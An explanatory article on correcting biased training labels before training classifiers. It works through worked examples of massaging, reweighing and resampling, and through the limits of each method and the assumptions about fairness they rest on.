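# Correcting biased training labels before learning: methods, justification and accuracy cost

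## What are biased training labels, and why correct them before learning?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as applicants to hire and applicants to turn away. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. They collect past cases with their outcomes, called training labels, and an algorithm searches for the rule that reproduces those labels with the fewest errors. Suppose a firm builds a hiring classifier from its own files, which list each applicant's education, experience and sex, with a label for whether a manager hired the person. If the managers hired men more readily than equally good women, a rule that marks women down will match the labels better than one that ignores sex, so the algorithm will learn to mark women down. The firm then applies its managers' old preference to every new applicant. Correcting the labels before learning means changing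 the data to remove this preference so that the algorithm doesn't learn it.

A member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London studied how the school chose applicants for interview and wrote a program to imitate those choices. The staff member adjusted the program by hand, as a learning algorithm would do automatically, until by 1979 its scores had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. It gave women and people with non-European names a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record, and as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview for that reason. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A Blot on the Profession* that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...".

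Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, reproduced the effect under controlled conditions. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's program, each with an admissions score between 4 and 20, and treated those scores as true. Then they injected bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's by the same average amount, up to 2.5 points each way. They trained models on the altered scores and admitted the top 20 percent of applicants by predicted score. As the injected bias grew, the share of women among those admitted fell to almost zero, and the average true score of the admitted class also fell. The models had no field for gender and worked mostly from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computed from the applicants' résumés, essays, transcripts and letters.

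### Terms

The *sensitive attribute* is the characteristic that may be the basis for discrimination, such as sex in the hiring example. *Recorded labels* are the outcomes in the training data, such as "hired" or "not hired". *Fair labels* are the outcomes that an unbiased process would have recorded for the same people, and they are usually unknown. If a prejudiced manager rejected a woman whom an unbiased panel would have hired, her recorded label is negative but her fair label is positive.

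*Label bias* is present when recorded labels differ from fair labels in a way that depends on group membership. If managers rejected 20 of 100 women who deserved an offer, but made an offer to every deserving man, the records have label bias. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) model it as a random flip of each fair label to its opposite, with a probability that depends only on that label and the person's group. This is a simplification, as they acknowledge, since a real manager may be more prejudiced against some women than others.

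*Selection bias* occurs when some combinations of group and outcome are over- or under-represented in the data, though each label may be right. Favier and colleagues give the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a likely case. The tax administration's model for choosing whom to audit drew heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreign nationals more readily than Dutch nationals who had done the same thing. Even if every fraud in such a file were genuine, the file would still exaggerate the share of fraud among foreigners. Hiring records can have both problems. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, point out that ratings of employability reflect the raters' prejudices, and that biased decisions early in recruitment then distort the pool of people on whom a firm later has data.

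A group's *base rate* is the share of its members with the positive label. In a widely used extract of US census data, 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women have the label "earns more than $50,000". The *demographic parity gap* is the favoured group's rate of positive labels, or of positive predictions, minus the disadvantaged group's rate.

*Equal opportunity* compares only people who have a positive label, and requires a classifier to predict "positive" for them at the same rate in each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion and illustrates it with loans, where people who would repay should have the same chance of getting one in each group. The criterion relies on the labels being correct. If hiring records list deserving women as "not hired", those women are left out of the comparison, and a classifier can satisfy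 the criterion while rejecting all of them.

Label bias can harm fairness more than a shortage of data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered training data and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. On the census income data, a standard model had an equal opportunity gap of 0.08 between men and women before any changes. Removing 80 percent of the women from the training data raised the gap only to 0.09. Keeping all the women but flipping a fifth of their positive labels to negative raised it to 0.21, as much as removing every woman did.

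### Ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, use a small invented table to explain their methods.

| Applicant | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | Native | High school | Board | Accepted |
| 2 | Male | Native | University | Board | Accepted |
| 3 | Male | Native | High school | Board | Accepted |
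| 4 | Male | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Accepted |
| 5 | Male | Non-native | University | Healthcare | Rejected |
| 6 | Female | Non-native | University | Education | Rejected |
| 7 | Female | Native | High school | Education | Rejected |
| 8 | Female | Native | None | Healthcare | Accepted |
| 9 | Female | Non-native | University | Education | Rejected |
| 10 | Female | Native | High school | Board | Accepted |

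Four of the five men and two of the five women have a positive label, so the demographic parity gap is 4/5 − 2/5 = 2/5, or 40 percentage points.

Kamiran and Calders defend this measure by its link to ordinary statistics. A statistician testing whether an employer treats two groups differently would compare the same two proportions. The gap between them is the size of the difference, and the test measures how easily chance could have produced it. Chance could easily have produced the gap in a table this small. If six acceptances fell at random on ten people, the men would get four or more about 26 percent of the time. Chance seldom explains the gap in real datasets, which have thousands of rows.

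Even when a gap is too large to be due to chance, its cause is still unclear. In the table, the three rejected women are the only people who applied for jobs in education. The only woman who applied for a board position got it, as did the men who applied, and the only woman who applied in healthcare got the job while one of two men did not. Ten rows are too few to show whether education was the hardest field to enter or the employer was harsher there because the applicants were women.

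### Three reasons for a gap

Kamiran and Calders describe three situations in which a gap may appear in real data. In one, an employment bureau wants to automate the matching of candidates to jobs, and counts a match as successful if the company hired the candidate. For senior positions, the companies had systematically favoured white men. The labels are wrong for the bureau's purpose because they reflect the company's prejudice as well as the candidate's suitability.

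In another example, several researchers survey patients in different hospitals and answer vague questions such as whether a patient is anxious. The researcher covering the hospitals around Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, so a model trained on the pooled answers will predict unusually high anxiety among patients there. The labels are again unreliable, even though nobody has discriminated against anyone, because the same patient would have received a different label elsewhere. Here, region is treated as the sensitive attribute. Anyone who removes the gap between regions assumes that the researchers differ more than the patients do, which could be false because Eindhoven might have more anxious patients.

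In the mortgage case, by contrast, the labels are correct, because the people recorded as defaulters did default. A borrower who loses a job may still repay if the family can help, but a bank can hardly observe that. If family support varies with ethnicity, ethnicity will predict default, and a bank that uses it will have a more accurate model. Kamiran and Calders still regard such profiling as ethically and legally unacceptable. Altering the labels would make the data less accurate, so the case for removing the gap has to rest on a view about what lenders should be allowed to do.

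It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour which of these situations produced it. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that an experimental system at Amazon, trained on ten years of mostly male résumés, marked down those containing the word "women's". Most people have blamed prejudice in the past hiring data. Isley and colleagues suggest another possible cause, the omission of job-relevant information correlated with gender. Before they injected any bias, their own model scored the male version of an application 0.67 points lower on average than the female version of the same application. When they gave the model more information about applicants, the difference almost disappeared, so it probably came from information missing from the embeddings rather than from prejudice among the admissions officers.

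### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Deleting the column for sex and training on the rest usually fails to correct the bias, because other columns reveal what the deleted one contained. Hardt and colleagues call this problem redundant encodings. In the census income data, for example, the column for a person's relationship within the family includes the values "husband" and "wife". St George's application forms did not record race, but its program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

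Kamiran and Calders measured the effect by training a decision tree, which classifies each case through a series of tests, on four datasets, with and without the sensitive attribute. That attribute was sex in both census datasets and the share of Black residents in Communities and Crimes, a dataset on American localities. For the German credit data, researchers commonly use age. The figures are demographic parity gaps in the tree's predictions.

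| Dataset | Gap with the attribute (%) | Gap without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| US census income | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 |

Deletion barely changed the gap on three of the four datasets, and the gap rose slightly on the US census data. On the Dutch census data, deletion cut the gap almost in half, to 18 points, which is still large. Kamiran and Calders call this persistence the redlining effect, after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, which can exclude an ethnic group without naming it.

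Isley and colleagues worked out how much of the bias gets through. Their result holds where the bias in a label depends only on the person's group:

model's bias = baseline + (difference in label bias) × (shift in apparent gender)

The model's bias is the average difference between its scores for the male and the female version of an application, and the baseline is what that difference would be without label bias. The last term is the change in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man when one swaps the gendered cues in the text, which was 91 percentage points in the paper's data. At the largest setting, the injected bias separated men and women by 5 points, and about 4.6 of those points passed into the model's scores. Deleting a gender column does not change the last term if the rest of the application still reveals gender.

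Ceccon and colleagues found the same dependence in other data. They used AUC to measure how well the remaining features predict the sensitive attribute. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the census income data, the features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, and flipping every positive label among women in the training data raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.08 to 0.55. In an employment dataset, the features predicted ethnicity with an AUC of only 0.68, and the same treatment raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.09.

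A developer can also remove the proxies, but that is difficult with text. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, trained models on synthetic CVs with scores biased against women. Of the 100 best test candidates by unbiased score, the models put 90 to 98 percent of the men in their top 100 but only 35 to 47 percent of the women. Removing names, pronouns and titles raised the women's figure to between 61 and 71 percent and lowered the men's to between 78 and 86. A separate model still predicted gender correctly for 75 to 80 percent of the edited CVs.

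### Where to intervene

Since hiding the attribute is not enough, researchers have tried to reduce the bias directly. *Pre-processing* changes the data before training, for instance by relabelling, reweighting or resampling cases. *In-processing* changes the training method, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal predictions. *Post-processing* adjusts the trained model's outputs, for instance by setting a separate cut-off score for each group, as Hardt and colleagues do. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications and found that 123 used pre-processing, 212 used in-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some counted in more than one category.

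Pre-processing suits label bias because it acts on the training data, where the bias is. It also lets a developer train any ordinary classifier on the corrected data, whereas many in-processing methods work only for one type, such as decision trees. The developer needs the sensitive attribute only during training. Separate cut-offs for each group require it for every new applicant, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid, both for legal reasons and because it seemed contradictory to consult a person's sex to make decisions independent of sex. However, pre-processing gives the developer no control once training begins, so training a classifier on data without a gap will probably reduce the gap in its predictions but may not remove it.

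### Two ways of measuring accuracy

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the labels, so when the recorded labels are biased, it depends on whether predictions are compared with those labels or with the fair labels an unbiased employer would have given. Suppose an unbiased employer would have accepted applicant 7 in the table above, rejected applicant 4, and otherwise made the same decisions as the real employer. A classifier that makes the unbiased employer's decisions would match all ten fair labels but only eight of the ten recorded ones. Because accuracy is usually measured against the recorded labels, this classifier would score 80 percent, while one that copied the records would score 100 percent despite matching only eight of the fair labels.

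Isley and colleagues saw such a reversal in their admissions data. Models that used the embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than a model restricted to 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses, but the restricted model predicted the original scores most accurately. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys therefore warn that error against biased scores measures how closely a model reproduces those scores, not how correct its predictions are.

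Kamiran and Calders nevertheless scored their classifiers against the recorded labels, because any other test would have required them to assume which people had received the wrong label. Such a test would then have favoured whichever method was based on the same assumption. They conceded that insisting on high accuracy "may be debatable" when the labels come from a biased process. This problem does not arise in the mortgage case, where the recorded and fair labels are the same. In other cases, checking a classifier against fair labels requires either simulated data, such as the synthetic CVs, or a dual-label dataset, which holds both a biased and a less biased label for each person.

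## How do relabelling, reweighing and resampling work?

Kamiran and Calders proposed three ways to close the gap in the training data. *Massaging* changes some of the recorded labels, *reweighing* makes some cases count for more than others, and *resampling* duplicates some cases and drops others. All three methods keep the overall share of positive labels the same, so the table of applicants still has six acceptances in ten. Kamiran and Calders wanted this because a positive decision often uses up something scarce, such as a bank's money for loans or a university's places.

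### Massaging

The developer first trains a ranker on the recorded labels. For the ten applicants, Kamiran and Calders used naive Bayes, a method that scores a case by how common each of its attribute values is among the accepted and among the rejected.

| Applicant | Sex | Recorded label | Ranker's score (%) | Label after massaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | Accepted | 98 | Accepted |
| 2 | Male | Accepted | 89 | Accepted |
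| 3 | Male | Accepted | 98 | Accepted |
| 4 | Male | Accepted | 69 | **Rejected** |
| 5 | Male | Rejected | 30 | Rejected |
| 6 | Female | Rejected | 2 | Rejected |
| 7 | Female | Rejected | 40 | **Accepted** |
| 8 | Female | Accepted | 76 | Accepted |
| 9 | Female | Rejected | 2 | Rejected |
| 10 | Female | Accepted | 93 | Accepted |

Next the developer makes two lists. The promotion candidates are the rejected women, with the highest score first: applicant 7 at 40 percent, then applicants 6 and 9 at 2 percent. The demotion candidates are the accepted men, with the lowest score first: applicant 4 at 69 percent, then applicants 2, 1 and 3. Each swap takes the top applicant from both lists and changes the woman's label to "accepted" and the man's to "rejected", so the number of acceptances stays at six.

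The number of swaps follows from the size of the gap. Write |Db| for the number of people in the disadvantaged group, |Dw| for the number in the favoured group and |D| for everyone. Each swap lowers the favoured group's rate by 1/|Dw| and raises the disadvantaged group's rate by 1/|Db|, so after M swaps:

new gap = old gap − M × (1/|Db| + 1/|Dw|) = old gap − M × |D| / (|Db| × |Dw|)

Setting the new gap to zero gives:

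M = old gap × |Db| × |Dw| / |D|

For the ten applicants, M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. After one swap, between applicants 7 and 4, three of the five men and three of the five women are accepted. When M is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a very small gap in the other direction.

Real datasets need many more swaps. The census income data has 16,192 women, 32,650 men and a gap of 19.45 points, so M is about 2,100, and massaging changes about 4,200 labels, or 9 percent of the dataset. Changing only women's labels would take about 3,150 changes but would increase the number of people with the positive label by more than a quarter. Kamiran and Calders prove that swapping in pairs closes the gap with the fewest possible changes if the total number of positive labels has to stay fixed.

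They take candidates from the top of each list because those cases lie closest to the ranker's cut-off, usually 50 percent. Relabelling applicant 1, whom the ranker scores at 98 percent, would contradict the labels of the people most like him and make the pattern harder for the classifier to learn. Hort and colleagues give the same reason in their survey, saying that changing borderline labels reduces accuracy the least.

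Kamiran and Calders also think that prejudice is most likely to have affected the decisions in borderline cases. This is plausible if managers judge most applicants on merit and are swayed by prejudice only when the decision is close. The assumption fails if an employer rejected even outstanding women. The ranker learns from the same records, so it would give those women low scores, and massaging would leave their labels unchanged.

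The swap in the example also widens the gap between ethnic groups. In the recorded labels, the employer accepted five of six native applicants and one of four non-native applicants. After massaging, all six natives have a positive label and none of the non-natives do, so a classifier could match every label by using ethnicity alone. Because the employer had rejected most non-native applicants and most applicants with a university degree, the ranker gave applicants 6 and 9, non-native women with university degrees, a score of 2 percent. It ranked applicant 7, a native woman who finished high school, above them. The invented ten-row table exaggerates the problem, but the method does nothing to prevent it in a larger file. Kamiran and Calders deal with one sensitive attribute at a time and leave combinations of attributes to future work.

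Other relabelling rules choose people differently. One by Luong and colleagues, described by Hort and colleagues, compares each person with their nearest neighbours in the data and relabels so that similar people get similar labels. Kamiran and Calders note that this rule continues until the labels are consistent, whereas massaging stops as soon as the gap is zero. They suspect that a court would prefer the consistent data, but are unsure whether a classifier trained on it would be free of discrimination. Massaging is still a standard baseline for new methods, for instance in *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025).

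### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders call massaging "rather intrusive" because it replaces what the records say about particular people. Reweighing leaves every label alone. It starts from the number of accepted women, rejected women, accepted men and rejected men that the file would contain if sex and outcome were statistically independent, and gives each case a weight that makes up the difference:

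weight = expected share / observed share = (share of the group × share of the label) / (share of cases with both)

Half the applicants are women, and 60 percent of applicants were accepted. If acceptance were independent of sex, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the data. They make up 20 percent, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives the other weights.

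| Group and label | Cases | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Cases × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |

The last column shows that the weighted gap is zero. Women and men each have a weighted total of 5, of which 3 is for acceptances. The weights also preserve the size of each group and the overall acceptance rate of 60 percent. This works for any file in which all four combinations of group and label occur, because multiplying the number of cases in each combination by their weight gives the group's size times the overall share of that label.

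An ordinary learning algorithm searches for the rule with the fewest errors. With weights, it searches for the rule whose errors have the smallest total weight, so rejecting a woman who was accepted in the training data adds 1.5 to the total, and rejecting a man who was accepted adds 0.75. Algorithms that work by counting cases, such as naive Bayes and decision trees, add up the cases' weights instead.

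When a combination has few cases, one person can have too much influence on the classifier. Applicant 5 is the only rejected man, so he makes up a fifth of the weighted data, and any oddity in his record has a large effect. The problem grows with the number of sensitive attributes. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, note that each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of weights. Using sex and ethnicity together would require eight, but the table has no rejected native man and no accepted non-native woman, and weighting can't make up for missing cases.

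The fairness toolkit AIF360 includes a reweighing routine. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, applied it to census income, criminal reoffending and German credit data, where the gaps between groups were 19.5, 13.5 and 7.5 points. Reweighing brought all three gaps to zero without changing any labels. A rival method that replaces each person's features with a coded version did far more damage, giving every applicant in the German data a positive label.

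### Resampling

For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders use the weights to decide how many copies of each person to include in the data. Their example has 40 people, 20 in each group. The disadvantaged group has 8 positive and 12 negative labels, and the favoured group has 12 positive and 8 negative, so the gap in positive rates is 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points. Half of all labels are positive, so if group and label were independent, each combination of the two would have 10 people. The developer therefore adds two copies of existing people to each combination that has 8 and removes two people from each that has 12.

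In *uniform sampling*, the developer draws 10 people at random from each combination, putting each back before the next draw, so some people appear more than once and others drop out. Repeating the procedure gives a different dataset each time.

Like massaging, *preferential sampling* uses a ranker to find the borderline cases. In the disadvantaged group, it duplicates the accepted members with the lowest scores and removes the rejected members with the highest. It does the opposite in the favoured group, removing the lowest-scoring accepted members and duplicating the highest-scoring rejected ones. After duplicating a person, the developer moves both copies to the end of the list so that the next person duplicated is someone else. The R package *fairmodels* (2021) offers both versions and allows the ranker to be a different kind of model from the final classifier.

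Preferential sampling would remove applicants 7 and 4 from the ten, the same two people whose labels massaging swaps, and add second copies of applicant 8, the accepted woman with the lowest score, and applicant 5, the only rejected man. Massaging therefore adds an example of a woman like applicant 7 getting the job, while preferential sampling only removes the example of her being turned down and gives more weight to a woman the employer did accept.

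### What each method needs

| Method | Needs a ranker | Needs a learner that accepts weights | Keeps the recorded labels | Keeps every original case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reweighing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform sampling | No | No | Yes | No |
| Preferential sampling | Yes | No | Yes | No |

All four need the sensitive attribute only for the people in the training data, not for new applicants.

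Weights may have little effect even on a learner that accepts them. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting the training data affected large neural networks early in training, but that the effect faded as training went on. Large networks can often fit every training case correctly, which leaves hardly any errors for the weights to multiply. Some techniques that restrain a network, such as a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to set the penalty to get the intended weighting. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) offers a mathematical model of the early phase, when the weights have an effect. A developer who wants to use reweighing with a large network may therefore have to stop training early, or use resampling or massaging instead and check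 the result.

### Why the gap can return in the predictions

*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) spells out what Kamiran and Calders assume when they expect corrected data to give corrected predictions, which is that the predictions are a reasonable approximation of the training labels. If a classifier reproduced the corrected labels perfectly, its gap on the training data would be zero. Real classifiers make errors, and the errors can favour one group:

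gap in predictions = gap in training labels + (favoured group's net errors − disadvantaged group's net errors)

A group's net errors are the share of its members whom the classifier wrongly accepts minus the share whom it wrongly rejects.

The ten applicants show how much this can matter. Suppose the developer uses the massaged labels, deletes sex and ethnicity, and allows the classifier a single test. One rule accepts everyone who applied for a board position. It matches eight of the ten labels but wrongly rejects two women, applicants 7 and 8. It accepts three of five men and one of five women, so the gap is 40 points, the same as before the correction. Another rule accepts everyone without a university degree. It also matches eight labels, but its errors are two men, one wrongly accepted and one wrongly rejected, so they cancel out and the gap is zero. Because both rules make two errors,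 an algorithm that only counts errors could choose either.

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, proved that a gap can remain in predictions even after a developer has removed it completely from the training data. They also showed that only methods that change nothing except labels can come with a guarantee about the gap in predictions. Massaging leaves the applicants unchanged, so the classifier's gap on the training data is a fair estimate of its gap on similar people later. Reweighing and resampling change the mix of people, so the classifier's gap on the altered data may differ from its gap in the real population.

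Even the estimate from unaltered people is subject to chance, and Zhang and colleagues give a limit for it. For a sample of n people, with n₁ in one group and n₂ in the other, the probability that the gap in the sample lies within t of the gap in the population is at least:

1 − 4 × exp(−t² × n₁ × n₂ / n)

With the group sizes in the census income data, the two gaps are within 2 points of each other with at least 94 percent probability. With ten applicants, the formula gives no useful guarantee. The formula also applies only to the recorded outcomes. The corresponding limit for a classifier's predictions is looser because the algorithm selected the classifier to fit that sample.

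Experiments confirm that the gap can come back in classifiers trained on corrected data. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) describes a test with four datasets from which an earlier method had removed almost all discrimination. The census income data had the smallest remaining gap, yet the classifiers trained on it had the largest gaps. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), reweighing narrowed the gaps in most simulated scenarios but left them some way from zero. Oldfield and colleagues likewise found that reweighing census data brought a logistic regression's gaps closer to zero at most cut-offs, though the gaps still varied with the cut-off.

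Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, used 3,000 simulated datasets with correct labels to measure how much of the gap between groups remains after reweighing. In some of their simulations, 13.5 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B had the positive label. Without reweighing, a logistic regression's rate of positive predictions was 4.1 percentage points higher for group A than for group B. Reweighing reduced the difference to 2.1 points.

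Their figures also explain why about half remained. A logistic regression works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a positive label divided by the chance of a negative one. Ionescu and colleagues show that, if the regression includes group membership and has the right form, reweighing moves each group's log-odds by a fixed amount:

shift = log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's own base rate

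When group A made up a fifth of the data, this moved A down by 0.26 and B up by about 0.08, which brought them 0.34 closer. But belonging to group A had added 0.7 to a person's log-odds in the simulation, so about half of the difference remained. Reweighing corrects only the difference in base rates, which is smaller than the 0.7 difference between people who are alike in every other feature. It is smaller because base rates average over people with very different features, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

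The same formula gives the smaller group the larger shift, because the overall base rate lies closer to the larger group's. When group A was the minority, the share of its positive cases that the classifier missed rose from 30.7 to 36.8 percent, or 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. The additional misses were real errors because the simulated labels were correct. If the records had undercounted group B's cases, the same shift might have been an improvement.

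### Which learners pass on more of the correction

In Kamiran and Calders's experiments, some combinations of method and classifier removed almost the whole gap. On the census income data, preferential sampling cut the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11 for a classifier that copies the majority label of a person's seven nearest neighbours. Preferential sampling can evidently work well on some data even though it has no guarantee. Massaging and preferential sampling generally did better than reweighing and uniform sampling, with a modest loss of accuracy against the recorded labels.

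Kamiran and Calders also noticed that massaging had more effect with unstable learners such as decision trees, whose results change a lot when the data changes a little, than with stable ones such as naive Bayes. To test this, they massaged the census data and trained nearest-neighbour classifiers that used between 1 and 19 neighbours. As the number of neighbours increased, so did the gap in the classifiers' predictions and their accuracy against the recorded labels.

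Massaging changes only a small number of labels, which explains the result. If the classifier uses only the nearest neighbour, a new applicant whose nearest neighbour is applicant 7 gets applicant 7's corrected label. If it takes a vote among 19 neighbours, the 18 with unaltered labels can easily outvote applicant 7. A stable learner smooths away deliberate corrections just as it smooths away errors in the data.

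This may not hold for reweighing. Ionescu and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier and found the largest effects in logistic regression, which is stable, and in a small neural network. When the disadvantaged group was a minority, reweighing reduced the share of the group's positive cases that the classifier missed by 11.2 percentage points for logistic regression, but by only 4.3 for a decision tree. They attribute this partly to the trees initially having smaller differences between groups. Another likely reason is that reweighing slightly changes the influence of every case, and a stable learner responds to such a broad change even though it would smooth away a few altered labels. A developer therefore has to measure the gap between groups in the chosen classifier's predictions, using people who were not in the training data.

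### Choosing weights by search

The reweighing formula sets the weights before the classifier is trained. A developer who cares about the gap in the predictions can instead try many sets of weights and keep those that give the best classifiers. Saini and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection.

Their algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, each with one weight between 0 and 2 for every combination of group and label. It trains classifiers with each set and records their predictive performance and the gap between groups. Sets that do well on both measures become parents. The algorithm makes new sets by mixing the weights of two parents and occasionally changing a weight at random, then keeps the best 20 of the old and new sets. It repeats this for 50 generations, so it evaluates about 1,000 sets of weights, whereas the formula needs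 only one calculation.

Saini and colleagues compared the evolved weights with Kamiran and Calders's weights and with equal weights. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on eleven datasets and scored each method by the range and quality of its trade-offs between predictive performance and fairness. The results depended on the measures they chose.

| Measure of performance | Measure of fairness | Datasets on which evolved weights beat both alternatives |
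|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | 10 of 11 |
| AUC | Demographic parity gap | 7 of 11 |
| AUC | Differences in missed positives | 5 of 11 |
| Accuracy | Differences in missed positives | 2 of 11 |

Across all the datasets, Kamiran and Calders's weights were not clearly better than equal weights on this score. However, the comparison somewhat favours the genetic algorithm, because a method with a single set of weights can hardly offer a wide range of compromises. The genetic algorithm could try 1,000 sets of weights, while each alternative had one set, which Saini and colleagues ran 1,000 times with different random starting points.

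Saini and colleagues suggest that the search did best on the demographic parity gap because a classifier can close that gap without helping anybody. In their six-person example, a classifier accepts nobody in group A and three of the four people in group B, so the gap is 75 points. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody in group A but only one person in group B, so the gap falls to 25 points while accuracy stays at four out of six. The original reweighing formula discourages this outcome because it holds the share of positive labels in the weighted data constant, which a free search does not do.

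### Choosing weights by influence

Kamiran and Calders give every accepted woman the same weight, although some cases may contribute much more to the gap than others. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) weights cases individually, based on each one's estimated effect on the model. An *influence function* estimates this effect from a single trained model, because removing each of thousands of cases in turn and retraining would take too long. It combines the direction in which the case pulls the model's parameters with a measure of how easily those parameters move.

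Yang and colleagues estimate each training case's total effect on the model's errors for the disadvantaged group and for the favoured group. They then reduce the weights of cases that increase the disadvantaged group's errors relative to the favoured group's. One version gives all these cases the same lower weight. The other gives each case its own weight, making the smallest total reduction that reaches a chosen level of fairness. The developer then retrains the model with the new weights.

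*IFFair* tested both versions on seven datasets with four measures of fairness, for a total of 28 combinations. With logistic regression, the version with a single lower weight at least halved the unfairness in 17 of them, and the version with individual weights did so in 19. *IFFair* gave a fairer result than other pre-processing methods in 254 of 304 comparisons, and in 85 of 106 with a neural network. These comparisons included related weights, inversely proportional to the size of each combination of group and label, but not Kamiran and Calders's own weights, so they don't show directly how much individual weights improve on the original formula.

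The genetic algorithm and *IFFair* also rely on the recorded labels to judge what counts as an error. If an employer wrongly rejected many women, a training case that helps the model reproduce those rejections reduces its measured errors for women, so *IFFair* would treat the case as helpful to them. Choosing weights more finely doesn't solve this, because the calculation includes no information about which labels are wrong.

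Influence functions can help find wrong labels if the developer has some correct ones. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, trained a neural network to tell handwritten fours from nines after relabelling a fifth of the nines as fours. They then scored each training image by how much it had contributed to the network's mistakes on test images. At one cut-off, this picked out almost 90 percent of the images with false labels and only 0.4 percent of the others. With chest X-rays, the falsely labelled images also tended to have higher scores. A developer could use such scores in place of a ranker to decide which labels to change, but calculating them requires knowing which test predictions are mistakes. That is easy to check for handwritten digits but harder in hiring, because a hiring file seldom shows which of the rejected applicants deserved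 the job.

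## Which differences between groups should a correction remove, and whose labels should change?

When nobody knows the fair labels, a correction has to start from an assumption about them. Massaging, reweighing and resampling close the whole gap in positive-label rates, which assumes that both groups would have the same base rate without discrimination. A developer could instead assume that men and women with the same qualifications would have the same chance of a positive label, and leave any gap due to differences in qualifications. The two assumptions can lead to very different changes to the same data.

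A developer who knows how large the gap between groups should be can still change the wrong people's labels. Favier and colleagues give the example of an American health-care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the labels made Black patients look healthier than they were. Raising the labels of randomly chosen Black patients could equalise the groups, but it would label some healthy people as ill and leave some ill people labelled as healthy.

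### Two assumptions about a fair world

Under *equal base rates*, each group has the same share of positive labels. Under *equal chances*, people with the same relevant features have the same chance of a positive label, whichever group they belong to:

equal base rates: P(positive | woman) = P(positive | man)

equal chances: P(positive | woman with features x) = P(positive | man with features x), for every x

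Favier and colleagues point out that both are extremes of a more general condition, in which a developer chooses some features and requires equal rates across groups among people who share them. Choosing no features gives equal base rates, and choosing every feature in the file gives the strictest version of equal chances.

One of their invented datasets shows how much the two can differ. It lists the sex, highest degree and outcome of 100 people, where the outcome can represent a hiring decision.

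| Highest degree | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Suppose a developer assumes that men and women with the same degree should have equal chances of acceptance, and thinks the men's labels are right. Women with a master's degree or a doctorate are accepted at two-thirds the rate of men with the same degree, so the developer changes the labels of two women with master's degrees and three with doctorates to "accepted". A gap of 31 percentage points remains between men's and women's overall acceptance rates, because more of the women have only a bachelor's degree.

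A developer who assumes equal base rates and uses massaging must make 11 swaps. Only seven of the rejected women have more than a bachelor's degree, so at least four of the 11 promotions go to women with a bachelor's, although the employer accepted no man at that level. If the ranker scores people by degree, all 11 demotions fall on men with master's degrees. Every woman with a master's then has a positive label, compared with 13 of the 32 men.

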